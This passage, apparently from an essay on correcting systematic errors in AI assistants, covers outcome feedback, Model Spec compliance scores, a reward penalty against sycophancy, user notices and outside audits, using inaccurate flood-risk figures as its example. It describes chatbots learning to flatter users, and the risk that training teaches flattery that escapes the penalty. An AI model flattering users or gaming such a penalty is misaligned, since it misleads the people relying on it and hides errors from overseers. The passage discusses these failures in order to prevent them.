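Outcome feedback can supply the missing information. One family can't learn its flood risk from experience, but an insurer with 10,000 such houses would expect about 200 floods a year if the risk were 2% and 100 if it were 1%. If the floods were independent, chance would usually move the lower figure by only about 10, so one year of records would be enough to tell the two risks apart. Real floods hit many houses at once, so the insurer would need records from several regions or years.

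Someone still has to collect the outcomes and match them to what the assistant said. Insurers have the flood records and developers have the conversations, but privacy rules may limit what they can share. Feedback also has a drawback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who had seen an adviser be right were more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

Developers can also test new versions against correct answers instead of past output. A version that corrected every flood figure would score very low on a test that counted changed answers as failures, even though comparing both versions with flood records would show a large improvement. The compatibility score from the assembly-line research avoids part of this problem because it excludes the old version's wrong answers.

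A written standard can serve as the benchmark when a question has no factual answer. OpenAI tests its models on examples drawn from the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant 84%. Among the slower reasoning models, GPT-5 Thinking scored 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. OpenAI believes the overall improvement is real, but says a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer policies. The company also writes the standard and runs the tests, so a model could pass despite a flaw that OpenAI's staff don't consider a flaw.

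Changing the training signal could stop flattery from growing. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example above, this penalty equals $\Delta$. It keeps the chatbot's rate of agreement from rising to 54%, but leaves it at the original 30%.

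The penalty also works only if a program can recognise agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a chatbot may agree by leaving out facts. If the program misses this kind of agreement, training may teach the chatbot to flatter in ways that escape the penalty. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced flattery. Developers could also have people other than the user rate answers, or reward correct answers directly when a computer can check them.

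Telling users about changes would help those who had already acted on the old answers. If the developer said that earlier flood figures were about half what they should have been, uninsured families would have a reason to reconsider. The notice would also warn people who had learned to double the old figures, who would otherwise turn a correct 2% into 4%. An explanation might also make the correction feel less like a fault, but this is conjecture, and advance notice did not placate GPT-4o's supporters.

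Outside audits are most useful when the developer benefits from the error. If reassuring answers bring better ratings and more repeat visits, the developer has a reason not to examine those answers too closely. Auditors would need access to both versions of the assistant, outcome data and the instructions given to raters. They should ask both leading and neutral questions, and test specialised models that a public document may not cover. Without the developer's records, they would be in the same position as the subpostmasters.

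Someone must be able to make the developer fix an error that an audit finds. Brandeis would tolerate a wrong but settled rule only where a legislature could correct it, and an auditor who can only publish a report cannot force a correction. A regulator could refuse to approve the assistant, or a large customer could refuse to buy it, until the developer fixed the flood figures. The families who relied on the old figures could then buy insurance before the next flood.
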